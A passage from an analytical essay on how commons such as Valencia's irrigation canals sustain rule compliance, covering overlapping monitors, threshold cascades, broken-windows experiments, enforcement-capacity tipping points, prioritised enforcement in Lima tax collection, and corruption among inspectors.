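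Ostrom also argued that the information people gain from watching each other makes up for the effort. A farmer who watches for two weeks and sees no theft learns that he can keep waiting his turn without being taken advantage of. If he catches someone, he learns whether it was a habitual thief or a desperate neighbour who normally follows the rules. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, when even the guards were tempted to steal water, all the men patrolled the dikes together at night so that they could watch each other.

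This argument is weaker than it seems. Ostrom expected a guard who caught someone to tell everyone eventually, and other farmers were likely to do the same. A farmer could then learn from gossip how well people were complying, without watching anybody. The information would benefit the whole community, which is the problem Elster had raised about punishment. The need for this information gives a farmer a private reason to watch only when news travels slowly or he doesn't trust what he hears. How easy it was to watch probably explains more, at least in Valencia, where a farmer who stayed at home would miss his water.

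### Layers above the canal

Ostrom's eighth design principle, nesting, means that small organisations sit inside larger ones. A farmer in Valencia shares a side canal with his immediate neighbours and a main canal with many more people. The syndics of the main canals meet as a committee to decide what to do when the river runs low. Above them are local, regional and national governments.

Nesting mostly divides up the work. A committee that shares a river among canals can't replace a guard who protects one farmer's turn. Nesting adds redundancy only if a higher level can do a lower level's job, as in fourteenth-century Murcia. If a landowner there defied a canal master, an overseer above the canal masters would seize his goods and make him pay. The overseer also judged disputes between canal masters and landowners, and anyone unhappy with his decision could appeal to the town's councillors.

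Valencia had a similar overseer for a few years around 1280, appointed by the king, whose men were allowed to carry arms. The city's leaders disliked having a royal official over their canals. In 1283 the king abolished the post and made other concessions in return for money to defend his lands against France. The leaders evidently thought that a royal backup took away too much of their independence.

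Royal authorities mostly left the canals alone but let dissatisfied farmers appeal to the king's courts, according to Glick's work as Peris-Albentosa (2015) summarises it in *Las huertas valencianas*. Medieval farmers therefore had a second judge, which farmers under the modern water court lack. Peris-Albentosa had argued earlier, in *El ejercicio de la autonomía local en las acequias* (2014), that the town and the crown both took part in decisions about the canals. This does not fit easily with Ostrom's statement that no outside authority played any role in day-to-day enforcement, although hearing an occasional appeal is different from patrolling a canal.

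Governments can also monitor each other. New York City gets 90% of its water from the Catskill and Delaware watersheds, where other people live and work. In 1997 the city, local governments and other groups signed an agreement to manage these watersheds together, as Hanlon, Olivier and Schlager recount in *Institutional adaptation and effectiveness over 18 years*. The city needed clean water, and the people living there wanted to protect their livelihoods.

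*Suspicious Collaborators* (Hanlon, Olivier and Schlager, 2019) examined who had authority under this agreement to monitor and penalise whom. State and federal bodies had most of the authority over water quality, and they held the city to account. Regional bodies held the watershed communities responsible for how they administered economic development.

Most of these checks complement one another, as the title of a related paper by Hanlon, *Complementary safeguards for robust regional watershed governance in a federation*, suggests. A regional body that checks a town's development spending can't replace a federal agency that checks the city's water. State and federal oversight of the same water comes closer to redundancy, but only if each government can detect a breach and penalise the city on its own.

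### What the survivors can show

All these systems survived, apart from New York's agreement. If farmers on canals that failed also watched their neighbours, employed guards and had a court, these checks can't explain why some systems lasted and others didn't. Ostrom said that her cases show only that lasting self-government is feasible, not that it is likely. Surveys that include failed commons are better suited to answering this objection.

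Historians have also questioned Ostrom's description of the surviving Spanish irrigation systems. *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este* (2011) concluded that some of her eight design principles were occasionally missing from them. It also reports that most Spanish specialists reject the idea that these systems were democratic or that irrigators could change the rules themselves. Peris-Albentosa compared the work of Ostrom, Glick and Maass with research published since the 1980s. He found that their central point about local autonomy holds up well, but he doubted that the members were mostly peasants or that the institutions were extremely stable.

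After these corrections, Ostrom's case is stronger for users watching each other than for users replacing bad guards. Many farmers around medieval Valencia rented their land from nobles, wealthy townspeople or monasteries, and only owners sat in the canal's assembly. A tenant waiting for water could still see a neighbour steal it, but if he saw the canal master favouring a friend, he could not vote to remove the canal master.

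The institutions are also younger than the canals. The court's existence is well documented from the Middle Ages onward, but it became a formal legal body only in recent centuries, according to the Universitat de València's *Tribunal de les Aigües*. Esquilache Martí and Guinot Rodríguez trace the present arrangement, in which a syndic heads the elected board, to nineteenth-century laws. Ostrom's evidence therefore combines fifteenth-century fines from Castellón with a largely modern account of who monitors whom in Valencia.

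A commons can evidently survive for a long time without a backup for every job, perhaps because the people who do those jobs seldom fail. Murcia's water court has five syndics and two inspectors, and officials draw a new court by lot every month. Orihuela's court has a single judge. The syndics there also elect a lieutenant, who could presumably sit when the judge is ill but would be less help if the judge were corrupt. Both systems lasted, as did the Japanese village that had no detectives.

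At least one attempt to manage irrigation across several communities failed on Valencia's own river. Sanchis Ibor (2016), in *Las instituciones intercomunitarias de gestión colectiva del riego*, studied the General Irrigation Syndicate of the Turia, which began in 1850 and had failed by 1883. The older canal communities outlived it and still send their syndics to the cathedral on Thursdays. They had their own guards and court, so they didn't need the larger body to catch water thieves.

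## Why one person's compliance depends on everyone else's

In Ostrom's account, guards and courts deter thieves and also reassure honest farmers. A farmer who waits his turn at the canal wants to know that his neighbours are waiting too. Her claim about overlapping checks depends on this need for reassurance. If honest farmers kept waiting whatever their neighbours did, a sleeping guard would let a few thieves through but wouldn't lead anyone else to break the rules.

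### Quasi-voluntary compliance

Margaret Levi explained why people pay taxes with the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, which is obedience that is chosen but backed by coercion. As Ostrom summarises the theory in *Governing the commons*, taxpayers comply when they are confident that the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and that other taxpayers will keep theirs, since nobody wants to be the "sucker" who pays while others don't.

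Levi thought conditional cooperation needed coercion, whereas earlier writers, such as the political scientist Robert Axelrod, had treated the two as alternatives. An honest taxpayer can't inspect his neighbours' returns, but if he knows the state pursues evaders, he has some reason to think his neighbours are paying.

A tax office that fails to enforce the law can lose far more revenue than habitual evaders owe. Suppose that out of 1,000 taxpayers, 50 will evade whenever they can, 50 will always pay, and 900 will pay as long as they think most others do. If the office stops auditing, only the 50 evaders stop paying at first. But if the 900 find out and lose confidence in each other, they stop too, bringing the total to 950.

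Levi's enforcer is normally a ruler, whereas Ostrom's users had to enforce the rules themselves. Their agreement made an exception for dire emergencies, so neighbours would not really see a farmer who steals water once, in a desperate week, as having broken it. The neighbour who catches him can impose a small fine and keep complying. Ostrom saw repeat offenders as the real threat and expected users to punish them more heavily, partly to stop others from copying them.

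People can also feel like suckers when nobody has clearly broken a rule. In Ostrom's example, each irrigator in a village must send one person for one day to clean the canal. If some send a child or a grandparent, the others will feel foolish for sending their strongest worker, who could have spent the day earning money. Eventually only children and old people turn up, and they can't do the heavy work. A guard who counted heads would still find full compliance every year, and so would a second guard. To stop this decline, the village needs somebody with the authority to decide who counts as a worker.

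### Punishing one violation by ending cooperation

In the models that Ostrom rejected, everybody else responds to one violation by cheating forever, which game theorists call a trigger strategy. If the two herders on Ostrom's meadow both follow this strategy, a herder who cheats gains 1 this season and loses 10 in every later season. Even a herder who values each season only a tenth as much as the previous one will not cheat.

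If nobody ever makes a mistake, nobody has to carry out this threat. But people in villages face hazards that can drive them to break a rule without meaning to cheat anybody, the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau explain in *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, part of a book from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. If this happens too often, cooperation may collapse.

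Even rare accidents can end cooperation. Suppose 100 farmers each take one turn of water every two weeks, and each breaks a rule by accident once in 1,000 turns. The village has 2,600 turns in a year, so the chance of a year without any accident is 0.999²⁶⁰⁰, or about 7%. If all the farmers followed a trigger strategy, cooperation would have about a 93% chance of ending for good within the year.

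A trigger strategy also punishes everyone who uses it. If one farmer steals, the other 99 can retaliate only by stealing too, which will ruin their own canal. Fining the thief would make more sense, but the model doesn't allow for fines, warnings or questions about what happened, because each player can only cooperate or cheat.

Real commons keep working despite a low, steady rate of violations. In 1980, members of a federation of nine irrigation associations in the Philippines each owed an average of about 39 days of work. Ostrom reports that they missed a little over two days each on average, so attendance was about 94%. Most of the associations had little trouble collecting fines for the missed days, and the dangerous work of rebuilding the dam continued.

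Ostrom didn't estimate how much cheating people would tolerate in any of her cases. Their tolerance presumably varies with the person and the circumstances, and the variation can matter a great deal.

### A hundred farmers and one theft

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices that depend on how many other people have already made them. His main example was a riot. One person will break a window even if he is alone, while others join only when the crowd is big enough to make arrest unlikely. Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

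A farmer's threshold is the number of thefts he has to see on a canal before he starts stealing. Farmers who follow a trigger strategy all have a threshold of 1, so each starts stealing after seeing a single theft.

Suppose instead that 100 farmers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The farmer with threshold 0 steals even if nobody else does. The farmer with threshold 1 sees this theft and steals too. Two thefts are enough for the farmer with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are stealing.

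If a farmer whose threshold is 2 replaces the one whose threshold is 1, the first farmer to steal still does so, but nobody else will steal after only one theft, so the number of thieves stays at one.

These villages are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. Yet a visitor would probably describe one as a village of thieves and the other as an honest village with a single rogue. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members are like from what the group does. His warning applies to Ostrom's cases too. Centuries of compliance on a canal don't prove that its farmers were unusually cooperative, because they may have had ordinary thresholds and a system that kept visible thefts rare.

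A gap in the thresholds also doesn't reliably stop a cascade. Suppose one of the two farmers with threshold 2 hears about the same theft from two people, thinks there were two thefts, and steals. Now there really are two thieves, so the other farmer with threshold 2 joins them, and the cascade runs to 100 after all.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated this kind of error in groups of 100 people whose thresholds varied around an average of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everybody and the rest failed. When people departed from their threshold about 3% of the time, the cascade reached everybody within 25 rounds. In groups of 1,000 it took 10 rounds, while outcomes in groups of 10 remained hard to predict. On these assumptions, a large irrigation system is less able than a small one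 to rely on a chance gap in people's thresholds to stop rule-breaking from spreading.

Macy and Evtushenko also note that Granovetter's original work included no empirical tests. His model shows that one theft could lead to a hundred, but finding out whether it would requires measuring real farmers' thresholds.

### Adding a second check

In the simplest version of Granovetter's model, people who join a riot never leave it. Representing Ostrom's argument requires two changes to the model. Farmers must go back to waiting their turn when the number of thefts they see falls below their threshold, and a second check must correct some thefts before other farmers see them, for example when a neighbour catches the thief and closes his gate.

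Suppose the guard falls ill during a dry week and 40 farmers steal. The thresholds again run from 0 to 99. Without a second check, everybody sees 40 thefts, which is enough for the 41 farmers with thresholds from 0 to 40 to steal in the next round. Then 42 steal, and so on until all 100 are stealing.

If a second check corrects half of the thefts in time, the other farmers see only 20, so the 21 farmers with thresholds from 0 to 20 steal in the next round. Correcting half of those thefts leaves between 10 and 11 visible, so 11 farmers steal in the round after that.

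| Round | Farmers stealing, no second check | Farmers stealing, half of thefts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 41 | 21 |
| 2 | 42 | 11 |
| 3 | 43 | 6 |
| 4 | 44 | 4 |
| 5 | 45 | 3 |
| 6 | 46 | 2 |
| Eventually | 100 | 2 |

The second check doesn't have to be very good. If it corrected only one theft in ten, the number of thieves would still fall from 40 to 10. With these thresholds, the number of thieves settles at roughly 1 divided by the share of thefts the check corrects.

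This result overstates how well the second check works, because the thresholds are so evenly spread. Each additional visible theft brings in exactly one more thief, so even a weak check turns growth into decline. Real people's thresholds might be bunched together. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and the spread that Macy and Evtushenko used (a standard deviation of 12.2), a check that corrects half of all thefts brings 40 thieves down to about 3. But if 60 farmers steal at the start, the number grows to about 97 despite the same check.

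The dividing line is 50 thieves, because the others then see 25 thefts, enough to make half of the village steal. This also assumes the second check can correct half of the thefts however many there are, which a court that meets weekly probably couldn't do.

In the model, every visible theft encourages others to steal, but Levi's theory suggests that people care whether the theft is punished. A farmer who hears that his neighbour stole water on Monday and paid a fine on Thursday has a reason to keep complying. A second check can therefore stop a cascade either by correcting the theft before many people see it or by making sure those who saw it hear about the punishment. If everyone on the canal sees a theft and the thief then settles privately with his neighbour, the check works only for the neighbour, because nobody else hears about the settlement.

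### Yamanaka and Shiwa

In the Japanese village of Yamanaka, nearly everybody broke the forest rules during the depression of the 1930s, and almost everyone knew that the others were doing it. Margaret McKean, in a passage Ostrom quotes, describes how villagers crept out at night to cut trees above the permitted size, and some used forbidden tools. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet because they sympathised and were confident that the problem was temporary and wouldn't really hurt the commons.

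Yamanaka's commons survived even though both the villagers' own restraint and the inspectors' enforcement had apparently failed. The villagers stole only when they were desperate, and they tried to limit what they took.

Whether this was a cascade depends on whether one counts the people who broke the rule or the wood they took. Nearly the whole village had broken the rule, which counts as a cascade in Granovetter's model, where a person either breaks the rule or doesn't. But the amount of wood taken never got out of control. The model leaves out this amount, which was crucial for the forest.

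Yamanaka is weaker evidence against conditional compliance than it first appears. The villagers were all poor at the same time, so poverty may have led each of them to steal whether or not the others did. Ostrom's conditional promise also makes an exception for dire emergencies, so villagers could see a neighbour cutting wood and still trust him to stop when times improved. Yamanaka does show that restraint can outlast enforcement, at least for a while, if people understand why their neighbours are breaking the rules.

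During a drought in Shiwa, all the men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over. The farmers tempted to alter the dikes were those at the downstream end of the irrigation system, including the guards. Ostrom used Shiwa to illustrate a situation in which a single violation may do so much harm, and bring the thief so much, that everyone must comply.

This is probably the clearest example in Ostrom's book of users replacing a check they expected to fail. Hiring more downstream farmers as guards wouldn't have helped much, since their crops would have needed water too. The joint patrol worked differently because every man on it was watched by others with an interest in stopping him. It also took a lot of effort, which is presumably why it ended with the drought.

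However, the Shiwa case doesn't show whether one theft would have led to others. As far as McKean's account goes, the men acted before the dikes were breached, and the damage from a single breach was reason enough to patrol even if nobody would have copied it.

Arun Agrawal's study of community forests in six villages in the Himalayan foothills of Uttar Pradesh, summarised by Baland and Platteau, comes closer to testing that. Villagers routinely grazed animals and cut fodder illegally, even where the village paid for guards and punished offenders. Yet three of the six forests were in good or excellent condition, so a forest can be healthy despite a steady level of rule-breaking.

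Agrawal also found people breaking rules because of what others got away with. Caste prejudice biased the reporting of offences, so members of dominant castes could break the rules freely. Harijans, who were at the bottom of the caste system, broke the rules as often as they could because they resented the Brahmins, the highest caste. This is close to the process Ostrom feared, but the Harijans were responding to unfair enforcement rather than simply to the number of violations. In Levi's terms, the authorities had failed to keep their side of the bargain. A second check staffed by more Brahmins would not have restored that bargain.

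### Experiments on seeing others break rules

It is hard to tell from a village case whether people copy each other's violations or just face the same temptations. An experimenter can separate these explanations by deciding who sees a violation. In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) did this in public places in the Dutch city of Groningen to test the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible signs of disorder and petty crime lead to more of both.

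In the first experiment, researchers attached a flyer to each bicycle in an alley that had no rubbish bins and a sign forbidding graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33% of cyclists littered by dropping the flyer or hanging it on another bicycle, compared with 69% when the walls were covered in graffiti.

The other experiments varied both the violation people noticed and the one they could commit. In two of them, an envelope with a visible five-euro note stuck out of a mailbox.

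| Violation people noticed | Violation they could commit | Without the first violation | With it | People observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in an alley | Littering | 33% | 69% | 77 and 77 |
| Bicycles locked to a fence | Using a closed entrance | 27% | 82% | 44 and 49 |
| Shopping carts left in a garage | Littering | 30% | 58% | 60 and 60 |
| Sound of illegal fireworks | Littering | 52% | 80% | 50 and 46 |
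| Graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing the envelope | 13% | 27% | 71 and 60 |
| Litter around a mailbox | Stealing the envelope | 13% | 25% | 71 and 72 |

The theft results are the most striking but the least secure. Both mailbox experiments used the same comparison group, in which about nine people stole the envelope. About 16 stole it when there was graffiti and 18 when there was litter. Keizer and colleagues report a P value of 0.047 for the effect of litter, but a standard two-sided test on their figures gives about 0.06, just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

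"The Spreading of Disorder" argues that evidence of other people's misbehaviour weakens a person's concern to act appropriately, so convenience or gain matters more. The paper adds that people probably weren't just concluding that they wouldn't get caught. The Groningen police generally tolerate littering but not theft, so litter is little reason to think a theft would go unpunished.

If they are right, violations can spread even among people who have made no promises to each other. Graffiti in an alley doesn't make suckers of the cyclists who park there. This gives Ostrom's argument a broader basis than Levi's theory does. But each experiment measured only how passers-by responded to a violation the experimenters had staged. Nobody observed whether the newly dropped flyers led to more littering, so the experiments do not show a cascade.

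*Comment on "The Spreading of Disorder"* (Torgler 2010) criticised parts of the Groningen study but found new evidence for the same effect. *Disorder in the Neighborhood* (Lanfear 2017) reports that researchers had also replicated it in several other European countries. *Revisiting Broken Windows* (Volker 2017), the largest test cited here, ran 84 field experiments in 33 neighbourhoods with 12,528 people, about 19 times as many as in the original study. The effect was smaller than the Groningen results had suggested, and it depended on the neighbourhood and the individual.

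Other researchers reject the theory altogether. Researchers at Northeastern University found that neighbourhood disorder does not cause people to break the law or commit more crimes (Northeastern University, 2019). This finding might be compatible with graffiti having a small effect on what someone does with a flyer a minute later, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that petty violations regularly grow into serious ones.

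How far a violation spreads may depend on how similar the next temptation is to the first. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024) describes laboratory experiments in which participants saw how one other person had reported the number shown on a die. Pay depended on the number reported, so people could gain by lying. Participants who saw a liar were 20.6 percentage points more likely to cheat on the same task than those who saw an honest report. The increase was 19.7 points on a task that involved comparing groups of dots. For crossing virtual red lights, which people regarded as less similar to the die task, it was only 6 points and not statistically significant.

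If these figures held for a canal, each person who saw a theft would become 20.6 percentage points more likely to steal, so a theft would need about five witnesses to cause one more (5 × 0.206 = 1.03). With fewer witnesses, the chain would tend to die out. If a second check stopped half of all thefts before anyone saw them, each remaining theft would need about ten witnesses to keep the chain going. The exact numbers are unreliable because farmers are not laboratory participants, and seeing five thefts may not have five times the effect of seeing one. But the calculation suggests that cascades are more likely where many people can see each violation, which is also where monitoring is easiest.

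Goerg and colleagues also found that participants who had seen a liar cheated more on both tasks when they did the die task themselves before the red-lights task. When a computer reported the correct number for them, so they could not lie, the effect on the lights task disappeared. This is the best experimental support here for the idea that a check can break a chain of violations. However, the computer prevented participants from imitating the liar in the first place, whereas a guard or a court usually acts after somebody has already stolen.

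Rule-breaking also spread to some extent outside the laboratory. Workers hired to catalogue books for a university library stole more pens if they had first collected information from newspaper articles about celebrities who evaded taxes. The increase was between 21 and 32 percentage points. These workers catalogued as many books as the others did.

### Relying on neighbours to punish

If violations can spread this way, someone in a village needs to respond to those the guards miss. Neighbours are the obvious people to do this, and in some places they need no help. Salmon fishermen at Teelin Bay in Ireland take turns at the best spots, where they can all see what the others are doing. Nobody there has the authority to reprimand an offender. According to Baland and Platteau, gossip in pubs and homes is apparently enough to stop people from cheating again, and violations are rare and minor.

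They doubt that this would work as well where people can't easily see each other. A farmer who reports a theft he noticed at night may make an enemy of the thief, and he can't be sure that anyone will act on his report. Anger can solve part of this problem, because people who feel cheated often want to punish the cheat even when doing so could hurt them. But anger also gives people a reason to accuse a rival falsely, especially if the accuser receives the fine.

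Neighbours may therefore be least reliable as a backup when the offender is a friend, an ally or somebody powerful. This is a serious weakness if compliance depends on trust. If villagers punish half of all thefts but never those committed by the leading families, everyone else may lose confidence in enforcement, as happened in the forests of Uttar Pradesh.

Severe punishments can also be hard to carry out. A village can threaten to expel a persistent thief, but it may need his labour to maintain the canal. If he knows this, he can promise to behave and expect the others to forgive him. Baland and Platteau think this problem is limited in an overused commons, where the remaining users may be glad to see him go. It matters more when the work requires everybody or when the users depend on each other in other parts of their lives.

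Their solution is a central authority that users regard as fair, supported by informal norms for situations that the written rules don't cover. They cite a study of irrigation in the Philippines in which 80% of systems smaller than 50 hectares had no formal guards, compared with 30% of those larger than 100 hectares. Farmers often patrolled their own canals even where guards did too, so guards in larger systems tended to supplement the farmers' monitoring rather than replace it.

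Appointed guards can also be corrupted. In the Japanese villages McKean studied, the worst abuse by the young detectives was to overlook repeated offences in exchange for sexual favours, and some fathers sent their daughters to cut grass for this purpose. The detectives rode in pairs and shared responsibility for their actions, but this evidently did not always prevent the abuse.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a check that fails. In *Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024), 288 students managed a simulated commons for real money. At first, some groups could neither communicate nor punish each other, some could do both, and some could punish but not communicate, which the experimenters intended as an experience of abusive enforcement. Half of the groups later received guidance on discussing whether and why to use penalties.

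Groups that started without enforcement, or could choose it after discussion, soon reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements. Those agreements worked well enough that the groups never discovered how penalties could improve on them. Without guidance, groups that had experienced failure tended to abandon enforcement or create cruder versions of it, and so cooperated less. Groups that received guidance learned to coordinate their penalties and did better. A village that has seen neighbours use fines for revenge may likewise decide against fines, and then have no other means of enforcement when its guard fails.

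## How many violations at once overwhelm enforcement

Because guards and judges have limited time, rule-breaking can also spread among people who don't feel cheated and have no wish to copy each other. When many people break a rule at once, each runs a smaller risk of punishment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a blog post by the crime-policy scholar Mark Kleiman, illustrates this with a classroom. If a child in a quiet class throws a spitball, the teacher can give him her full attention. In an unruly class, she is too busy breaking up a fight to rebuke him or the six others misbehaving. The same children and teacher could end up in either situation, depending on a few accidents at the start of the lesson.

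### The tipping point

Suppose enforcers see every violation but can punish only C of them a week. C is their enforcement capacity. If V people break the rule, and V is larger than C, each has a C/V chance of punishment. With a fine of F, a violator expects to pay CF/V. If breaking the rule brings a gain of g, it pays when

*g* > CF/V, which is the same as V > CF/*g*

The tipping point is CF/*g*. In a village of 100 farmers where a stolen turn of water is worth 10, the fine is 100 and the court can fine five thieves a week, the tipping point is 5 × 100 / 10 = 50 thieves. When fewer than 50 farmers steal, theft costs more than it brings, so the thieves have reason to stop. When more than 50 steal, the honest farmers have reason to join them. If illness cuts the court's capacity to two thieves a week, the tipping point falls to 20.

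The table shows what happens after a dry week in which 40 farmers steal.

| Thieves the village can fine per week | Tipping point | Each thief's expected fine | Number of thieves then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 | Rises |
| 5 | 50 | 12.5 | Falls |
| 10 | 100 | 25 | Falls |

A drought makes more farmers desperate and raises the value of stolen water. If that value doubles to 20, the tipping point of the five-fine court drops from 50 to 25 as the number of thieves rises.

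Extra guards don't help when the court is overloaded. If guards notice only half of all thefts, they still report 25 of 50 thieves, five times as many as the court can fine. Each thief's risk of being fined is 10%, the same as if the guards had seen all 50.

The formula requires a fine at least as large as the gain, but fines that large were rare in Ostrom's long-lived commons. F must include shame and lost reputation for the formula to apply there, and these may matter less once half the village is stealing.

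### What a second court adds

A second court that can also fine five thieves a week raises the tipping point to 100, if the two courts fine different people. Stealing then breaks even only when the whole village steals.

The village can lose one of its two courts only if few enough people are stealing. With 40 thieves, either court alone can make theft unprofitable, but with 60 the village needs both, and closing either one is enough to set off a cascade. A village could therefore believe for years that it had a backup court, then discover that it needs both when a drought drives more people to steal.

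The second court adds nothing if both courts depend on one guard who can write up only five cases a week. The courts can fine ten thieves between them but hear about only five, so the tipping point stays at 50. If the guard falls asleep, they hear about none, and any theft is profitable. Because the guard is in series with both courts, the village benefits from the second court only if someone else, such as the wronged farmer, can also bring cases.

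### Why the village does not recover by itself

Suppose a judge is ill, so the court can fine only two thieves a week, and 30 farmers steal. Because 30 is above the tipping point of 20, others join in until all 100 are stealing. When the judge recovers, the court can again fine five thieves a week, but each of the 100 thieves has only a 5% chance of paying the fine of 100. The expected fine is 5, which is less than the 10 the water is worth, so the stealing continues.

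If the judge had been healthy, theft would have died out even after a week with 30 thefts. The village now has the same court and the same farmers as before his illness, but its canal is in ruins. To make theft unprofitable when everyone steals, the court would have to fine more than ten people a week. Once the farmers had stopped stealing, it could return to a capacity of five, which would keep order unless more than 50 of them stole at once. Kleiman likewise thought that a temporary increase in enforcement could have a lasting effect if it moved a group from high to low violation.

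More enforcement can also lead to less punishment. A village court that can fine only nine people a week will keep fining nine because theft stays common, whereas raising its capacity to 11 will soon stop the thefts and leave nobody to fine. *When Brute Force Fails*, a research report submitted to the US Department of Justice, describes this pattern as an inverted U. As the punishment per crime rises, total punishment first increases and then falls, because people commit fewer crimes.

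### Punishing in a fixed order

Five fines a week achieve nothing when the court spreads them over 100 thieves, but a village that can't afford a bigger court can concentrate them. It could announce that the court will deal first with 40 named farmers. Even if all 40 go on stealing, each has a 12.5% chance of a fine, and the expected fine of 12.5 is more than the water is worth, so each does better by stopping, whatever the others do. Once they stop, they no longer use up any fines, and the court can stop the next 40 in the same way, and then the last 20, while keeping the first group at the head of the line.

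In *The dynamics of deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) argue that a higher chance of punishment can tip a group into compliance and so reduce the amount of punishment inflicted. Kleiman called the step-by-step method "dynamic concentration" and explained its logic in a blog post using a two-player game.

Al and Bob each choose whether to obey a rule. Obeying costs $10 and the penalty for disobeying is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. Al chooses first. If he disobeys, Bob can obey for $10 or disobey and face a 50% chance of paying $15, which costs him $7.50 on average, so Bob will disobey too. Al can predict this, so he expects disobeying to cost him $7.50 on average as well. Both therefore disobey, and the enforcer punishes one of them.

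Now suppose the enforcer announces that if both disobey, Al will be the one to pay. Al is then certain to pay $15 if he disobeys, so he obeys. That leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so he obeys too. The enforcer punishes nobody and has no more capacity than before.

Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, proved a similar result for any number of taxpayers. If a tax office with limited capacity picks defaulters at random, there are two stable outcomes: everyone settles or nobody does. If it collects in an order known in advance, the only stable outcome is that everyone settles. The taxpayers at the top of the list settle because the office will certainly collect from them. Those next in line realise that they are now at the top, so they settle too, and so on down the list.

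This takes more reasoning than most people do. Kapon and colleagues point out that people in laboratory experiments rarely think more than two or three steps ahead, and a long list needs many more. The same economists, Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, had earlier tested the idea in the laboratory. In *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2022), they found that a fixed order raised more money than random enforcement only when players received updates on their place in line as others settled. With these updates, players did not have to predict what everyone ahead of them would do.

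People who can't comply are a harder problem. If five of the first 40 farmers are too desperate to stop stealing, they use up all five fines every week and the court never reaches the second group. Chassang and colleagues derive a limit for large populations. If the tax office can collect by force from one taxpayer in 20, and one in ten can't pay, following a fixed order lets it collect from only about the first half of the list.

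Choosing whom to punish first can also look like bias. In the Himalayan villages that Agrawal studied, unfair enforcement was one reason people broke the rules, and a list headed by the poorest families would have made that worse. Drawing lots to set the order, as the Alanya fishers do to assign fishing sites, would avoid this.

Another approach is to let the offenders set the order of enforcement. Operation Ceasefire, a programme against gang killings in several American cities, publicly directs police resources to homicides in the order they happen, so no gang wants to commit the first one. Chassang and colleagues say it had varying success. Kleiman cites two other American programmes, HOPE for people on probation and a low-arrest drug crackdown in High Point, to illustrate that the method is feasible, not to test the model.

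### Property tax in Lima

The best field test comes from Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima. In 2021, Kapon and colleagues worked with its tax office to collect from 13,432 property owners who had missed the first payment of the year. The office could send thousands of formal writs a month, but it could carry out only about 400 garnishments, which take the money from a debtor's bank account and were its main means of forcing people to pay.

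The office followed its usual practice for a randomly chosen half of the debtors. It notified them all at once, sent writs to most of them, waited, and then garnished some accounts. It ranked the other half by how much they owed and how likely they were to pay. It sent the top 400 a letter with a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which it would garnish their accounts. As people paid, others took their places.

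| | Usual practice | Priority order |
|---|---|---|
| Debtors who received a writ | 3,620 | 1,306 |
| Accounts garnished | 531 | 533 |
| Share of unpaid writs that led to garnishment | 31% | over 97% |

After five months the office had collected 9.2% more from the priority group, with nearly the same number of garnishments. A few large payments can distort that comparison, and adjusting for them lowers the estimated gain to 7.5%. The true effect may be larger, because the new method took less work and its staff often used the time saved to help with the usual method.

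Some of the benefit seems to have lasted. Debtors who ranked high enough to be in the first group also fell less far behind in the next quarter, by a little under 25% of what they had originally owed.

The experiment shows that concentrating threats can make the same enforcement capacity more effective, but it does not show a community tipping from one stable state to another. Jesús María normally collects most of its taxes eventually, so there was no collapse to reverse, and a 9% gain is far less than would result from everyone starting to pay.

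Timing also mattered, though the simplest model leaves it out. In practice, garnishments came about nine weeks after the threat instead of six. Kapon and colleagues simulated keeping strictly to six weeks, with a smaller top group to limit the number of garnishments. The estimated gain shrank to 1.8%, too small to distinguish from zero. Many people need time to find the money, so an office that acts too soon uses its capacity on debtors who were about to pay.

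Two other results don't fit the theory well. Under the usual practice, fewer than a third of unpaid writs led to anything, yet a writ was almost as effective at getting people to pay as a place in the top group. And debtors at the bottom of the order, whose letters implied that nobody would pursue them soon, paid slightly less readily than those under the usual practice. In a village where most people still obey, announcing whom the court will punish first could therefore tempt everyone else to steal.

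### When the enforcers take bribes

Enforcers can also have a tipping point. In *How corruption may corrupt*, Andvig and Moene (1990) modelled officials for whom bribery becomes more profitable as more of their colleagues take bribes. Their organisation can settle into either low or high corruption.

Suppose that whenever an inspector handles a theft, another inspector picked at random reviews the case. An honest reviewer reports any bribe, and the inspector who took it pays a penalty of twice the amount, but a corrupt reviewer keeps quiet. If three-quarters of the inspectors are honest, the average penalty for taking a bribe is 1.5 times the bribe, so bribery doesn't pay. If only a quarter are honest, the average penalty is half the bribe, so bribery pays. The tipping point is where half of the inspectors are corrupt, because the average penalty then equals the bribe.

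Bribery among inspectors also lowers the farmers' tipping point. If the village has five inspectors who can each deal with one thief a week, and three of them take bribes, it can deal with two thieves a week instead of five, and the farmers' tipping point falls from 50 to 20. The thefts that follow mean more thieves have a reason to offer bribes, so theft and bribery increase each other, even though every farmer and inspector may think the rules are fair.

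Outside review of the inspectors can break this circle. If an honest outsider reviews 60% of cases, a bribe-taker loses at least 1.2 times the bribe on average, even if all his colleagues are corrupt. Bribery then never pays, so the corrupt outcome is no longer stable.

### How well the models fit real behaviour

The closest measurement of overloaded enforcement comes from Italy. In *The tax evasion social multiplier*, Galbiati and Zanella (2012) used audits of about 80,000 small businesses and professionals to estimate how much evasion by some makes evasion safer for others by taking up the local tax office's time. They found a multiplier of about 3, so if something leads businesses to hide an extra €1,000 each on average, the increase ends up at about €3,000 each. They note that this effect lasts only until the tax authority adjusts its auditing resources.

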